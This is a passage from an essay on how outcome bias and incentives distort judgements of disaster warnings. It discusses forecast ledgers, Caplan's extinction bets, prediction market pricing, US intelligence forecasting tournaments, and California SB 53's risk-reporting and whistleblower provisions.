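Choosing a ledger's entries by their outcome brings back the asymmetry the ledger is supposed to remove. Suppose experts correctly give each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 5% chance. An archive of failed warnings would list about 95 of those forecasts as errors, even though the probabilities were correct. A collection of disasters that experts had called unlikely would include the other five or so and make the same experts look complacent.

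A few chosen cases can mislead even a careful scholar. The economist Albert Hirschman studied 11 large projects and concluded that ingenuity typically rescues planners who underestimate how difficult a project will be. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, studied 2,062 projects and found that such rescues were rare.

AI Forecast Ledger counts hits as well as failures, publishes a grading rule for each forecast and has two AI models check its verdicts blind. But it added Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, along with the rule for grading it, only in June 2026, when what had happened to the profession was already known. The rule tests whether demand for radiologists fell, although Hinton had said that AI would do better than radiologists.

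The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months in each edition and grades them in the next, without changing the wording. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were "partials". The report grades its own predictions, and partials allow a lot of discretion. Its score for the 2025 predictions is 20% if partials count for nothing and 45% if they count for half.

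They also state no probabilities. A hit rate of 48% would be impressive for predictions that had seemed 20% likely and poor for ones that had seemed 80% likely. Even a stated probability doesn't help if the ledger ignores it. *2025 in AI predictions* grades sceptics as well as enthusiasts. It gives the verdict "False" to a forecast that AI had a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, although one failure is weak evidence that 60% was too high.

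A fair record of forecasts would log each one before anyone knew the outcome, with a probability, a deadline and a fixed test, and would include people who underpredict catastrophe as well as those who overpredict it. Few public predictions are precise enough for this. The Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes an attempt to check 141 expert predictions about AI and law, none of which came with a probability, a concrete deadline or a test. Outsiders also need to be able to redo the grading. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, Habib (2026) published scores for 32 of his company's forecasts but had to withdraw the scores after an audit found errors.

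Even a fair record of public predictions mostly penalises false alarms, because someone who never mentioned a danger has no prediction to score. Forecasters can also pad their records with easy predictions. An organiser could prevent both problems by asking everyone the same questions and recording who declined to answer, but prominent commentators have little reason to agree to that.

### Betting on extinction

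Paul Ehrlich paid Julian Simon at the end of their ten-year bet, but someone who bets that humanity will die out cannot collect after winning. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), describes a bet that avoids this problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, so Yudkowsky can spend the money even if he turns out to be right. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

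This makes the bet a kind of loan. Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, and Caplan calls the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. Let p be the chance that AI ends the world in time, and r the real interest rate at which Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow. He gains on average when

(1 − p) × 200/(1 + r)^13 < 100.

If r is 2%, he gains only if p is above about 35%, but if r is 5.5%, he gains however small p is. We therefore can't infer what he believes from the fact that he accepted.

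Nine years later, Caplan made the same bet with Greg Colbourn, who wants a pause in AI development. Caplan paid $250 and expects $500 in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). That equals about 19% annual interest, so Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence of what he believes.

Colbourn had other motives too, as he explained in the discussion of an earlier and larger bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In 2024 his opponent gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn owes him or his heirs twice that, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to pay, so he expected roughly to break even. But his main aims were to fund the campaign and show how serious he was. He would get publicity even if his estimate was far too high.

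Repayment is also hard to secure. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save, and if he locks money away to guarantee repayment, the advance is no use to him. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. He preferred to offer his public reputation as security, but the arrangement would then depend on reputation, which it was meant to replace with money.

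Extinction bets also penalise false alarms more than misses, because nobody would be left after an extinction to think less of the person who bet against it. A bet on something that people would survive penalises the two errors more evenly. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan decides whether it has, so this arrangement works only between people who trust each other.

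### Prediction markets and rankings

Prediction markets let strangers bet on whether an event will happen. A contract pays $1 if it does, so a price of 5 cents suggests a 5% chance. The two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, had passed $150 billion in total trading by April 2026, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026). In principle, traders lose money whether they exaggerate a danger or play it down.

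Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price when the event is distant. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening within ten years and safe bonds pay 3% a year. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if there is no disaster is worth 99 cents on average at that time, or about 74 cents today. A trader who knows the true risk will therefore bet against the disaster only if the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the disaster happens, is priced above 26 cents. She will buy that opposite contract only if it is priced below 0.7 cents. At any price in between, she expects to earn more from bonds.

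Prediction markets tend to overprice unlikely events because a bet against such an event ties up most of a dollar, while a bet on it ties up a few cents (Maresca 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). In theory, a market that resolves in two years would price a 5% risk at about 11%. Maresca's simulation with AI traders produced a much smaller average error, 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest on open bets removed most of the loss in accuracy. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay such interest. But AI traders may be more rational than people, and an earlier study of human traders found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points.

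*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found the same pattern in 353 million real trades. Le's estimates imply that a political contract on Kalshi priced at 10 cents more than a month before settlement has only about a 2% chance of paying out, assuming prices have no general lean towards yes or no. A market on extinction would be even less informative, because a contract that pays out after everyone is dead is worth nothing to its buyer, whatever the risk.

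Traders can also move a price with false news. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports that an unknown firm published a poll in 2017 that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of a sitting senator. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70. A political scientist suspected that the firm wanted to move the market, though mainly to fool journalists. Someone could do the same with a fake report of an outbreak.

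Forecasting websites that don't use money usually rank their users. Rankings reward exaggeration and choosing easy questions, and they also discourage people from sharing what they know. A forecaster who finds evidence of danger would help her rivals by publishing it, which may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open come without an explanation. One of the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the median forecast. If many people do that, the median will be slow to respond to a new threat.

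### Tournaments in American intelligence

Scored tournaments were supposed to end accountability ping-pong, because critics who demanded fewer misses would see how many more false alarms would result. From 2010 to 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored a large tournament called ACE, in which teams of researchers forecast events such as clashes in the East China Sea. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the organisers used the Brier score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers's Good Judgment Project won, and its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The target was to beat the best existing forecasts by 50%, and the team beat them by more than 70%, according to *ACE Forecasting*.

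It is less clear how much better such methods are than ordinary intelligence analysis. The agencies also ran a secret prediction market, in which about 4,300 people traded for points. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. But the reports gave no numerical probabilities, so other analysts had to estimate the probabilities their wording implied. *Too soon to tell* (2019) adds that people who volunteer for a prediction market may be better forecasters to begin with.

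The agencies hardly used the forecasts, whatever their true advantage. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 officials who knew the programmes. Finished intelligence reports cited the forecasts about twice a year, and the market closed when its funding ran out in 2020. Of the interviewees, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics, 56% blamed a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. One suspected that middle managers feared a system that "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate".

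Another official argued that important decisions rarely depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. That may be true of most foreign policy, but for a rare disaster the difference between 0.1% and 2% can determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, and 60% of the officials said yes. Others thought that analysts would do this only as a formality. The agencies had still not adopted crowd forecasting widely by December 2024, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urged them to. ACE may have had more influence abroad. According to *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, it inspired Britain to set up a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar.

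### Making it safer to warn

Ledgers, bets and tournaments all increase the penalty for errors, which could make nervous experts even less willing to speak. Other proposals would make speaking less risky. Because participants in *Crying wolf* were more willing to warn anonymously, Caviola and colleagues suggest a channel that would publish an expert's estimate, evidence and qualifications without revealing the expert's identity.

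Anonymity removes a forecaster's track record. If she loses nothing by a false alarm, she can raise as many as she likes, and so can a crank or a rival company. An independent office could reduce this problem by checking her qualifications, giving her a permanent number and publishing her scores under it. But a record on rare disasters would take decades to build, and in a small field colleagues might recognise her from her evidence. Anonymous warnings are most useful when other people can check the evidence.

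Caviola and colleagues also suggest asking experts for risk estimates at regular intervals, so that nobody has to volunteer a warning. This could penalise misses as well as false alarms, since experts who say 0.1% would be on record along with those who say 10%. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, applies a similar idea to companies. According to CalMatters, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But each company assesses itself, and the state keeps the summaries confidential, so the public can't check them. The results would be harder to manipulate if an outsider collected estimates from individual employees and published the median and range. There seems to be little evidence yet on how honestly people answer such requests.

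A joint statement, such as the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, protects signatories by spreading the blame. No individual suffers much if a letter with a thousand names proves wrong, whether it overpredicted or underpredicted catastrophe. People may also sign because others have, so the number of signatures can exaggerate how many reached the same view independently. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking each person for a probability before showing them who else had signed.

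None of this helps someone whose employer finds out and fires her. Before SB 53, California's whistleblower protections covered only employees who reported violations of the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That left out contractors, who test many AI models for safety, and employees who reported new dangers that may not break any law. SB 53 also protects covered employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the whistleblower every month and inform directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

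Protection under the law depends on whether the employee had reasonable cause for concern, so she doesn't lose it just because no disaster follows. But the law has large gaps. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. It now applies mainly to staff who work on safety risks. It doesn't cover warnings posted on social media. A danger must also be "specific and substantial", and a court might decide that a 2% risk isn't. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could abuse the law by reporting a danger first.

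Employers can usually give another reason for a dismissal. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) describes such a dispute between OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers. Legal protection is of limited use if nobody outside the company can see enough to tell which reason is the real one.

### Judging what was known at the time

People will still be afraid to warn, or to stay calm, if reviewers judge them by what happened. Asking reviewers to consider only what was known at the time is not enough, since the heart operation experiment found outcome bias even in people who said the outcome shouldn't count. Experts show this bias too. In an experiment published in JAMA in 1991, 112 anaesthetists judged whether injured patients had received appropriate care. They read the same cases with either a temporary or a permanent injury, and the share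 of favourable ratings was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers should work better, since they can't be influenced by what they don't know. An agency that monitors volcanoes could give them files that end on the day of the decision, including some from quiet periods when nobody issued a warning. This would penalise both unjustified warnings and unjustified silence, whereas inquiries held only after disasters focus mainly on misses. Officials could still protect themselves by keeping their doubts out of the files.

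Reviewers can't set aside their knowledge that a pandemic happened, but a panel can avoid this problem by reporting before the outcome is known. If a panel had reviewed the swine flu programme in September 1976, it could have asked what would make the CDC stop the programme, without knowing whether the virus would return.

Officials can also agree in advance when to act. If a government has announced that it will order a vaccine whenever the risk of a pandemic exceeds 1%, an expert only has to supply the probability, and a quiet year doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The expert could still cheat by reporting 0.9% when she believes the risk is 1.2%. SB 53 makes AI developers publish and annually update frameworks that describe their risk thresholds, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But the companies choose the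 thresholds themselves, so a company whose model is about to cross one has an incentive to raise it.

A threshold based on something countable is harder to manipulate, but it may measure the wrong thing. WHO's declaration of a pandemic in 2009 depended on how widely the virus had spread, so it triggered Europe's vaccine contracts even though the disease was mostly mild. Having the contracts in place beforehand didn't protect WHO from blame.

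That is only one case, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether agreed thresholds reduce outcome bias in judgements of disaster warnings. An experiment could describe an official who evacuates a town at a 5% risk of an eruption. Half the participants would read that a published rule required evacuation at that level, and the other half that she had decided alone. Within each group, some would read that the volcano erupted and others that it did not. If the rule reduces outcome bias, the outcome should affect people's ratings of the official less when she followed the rule.
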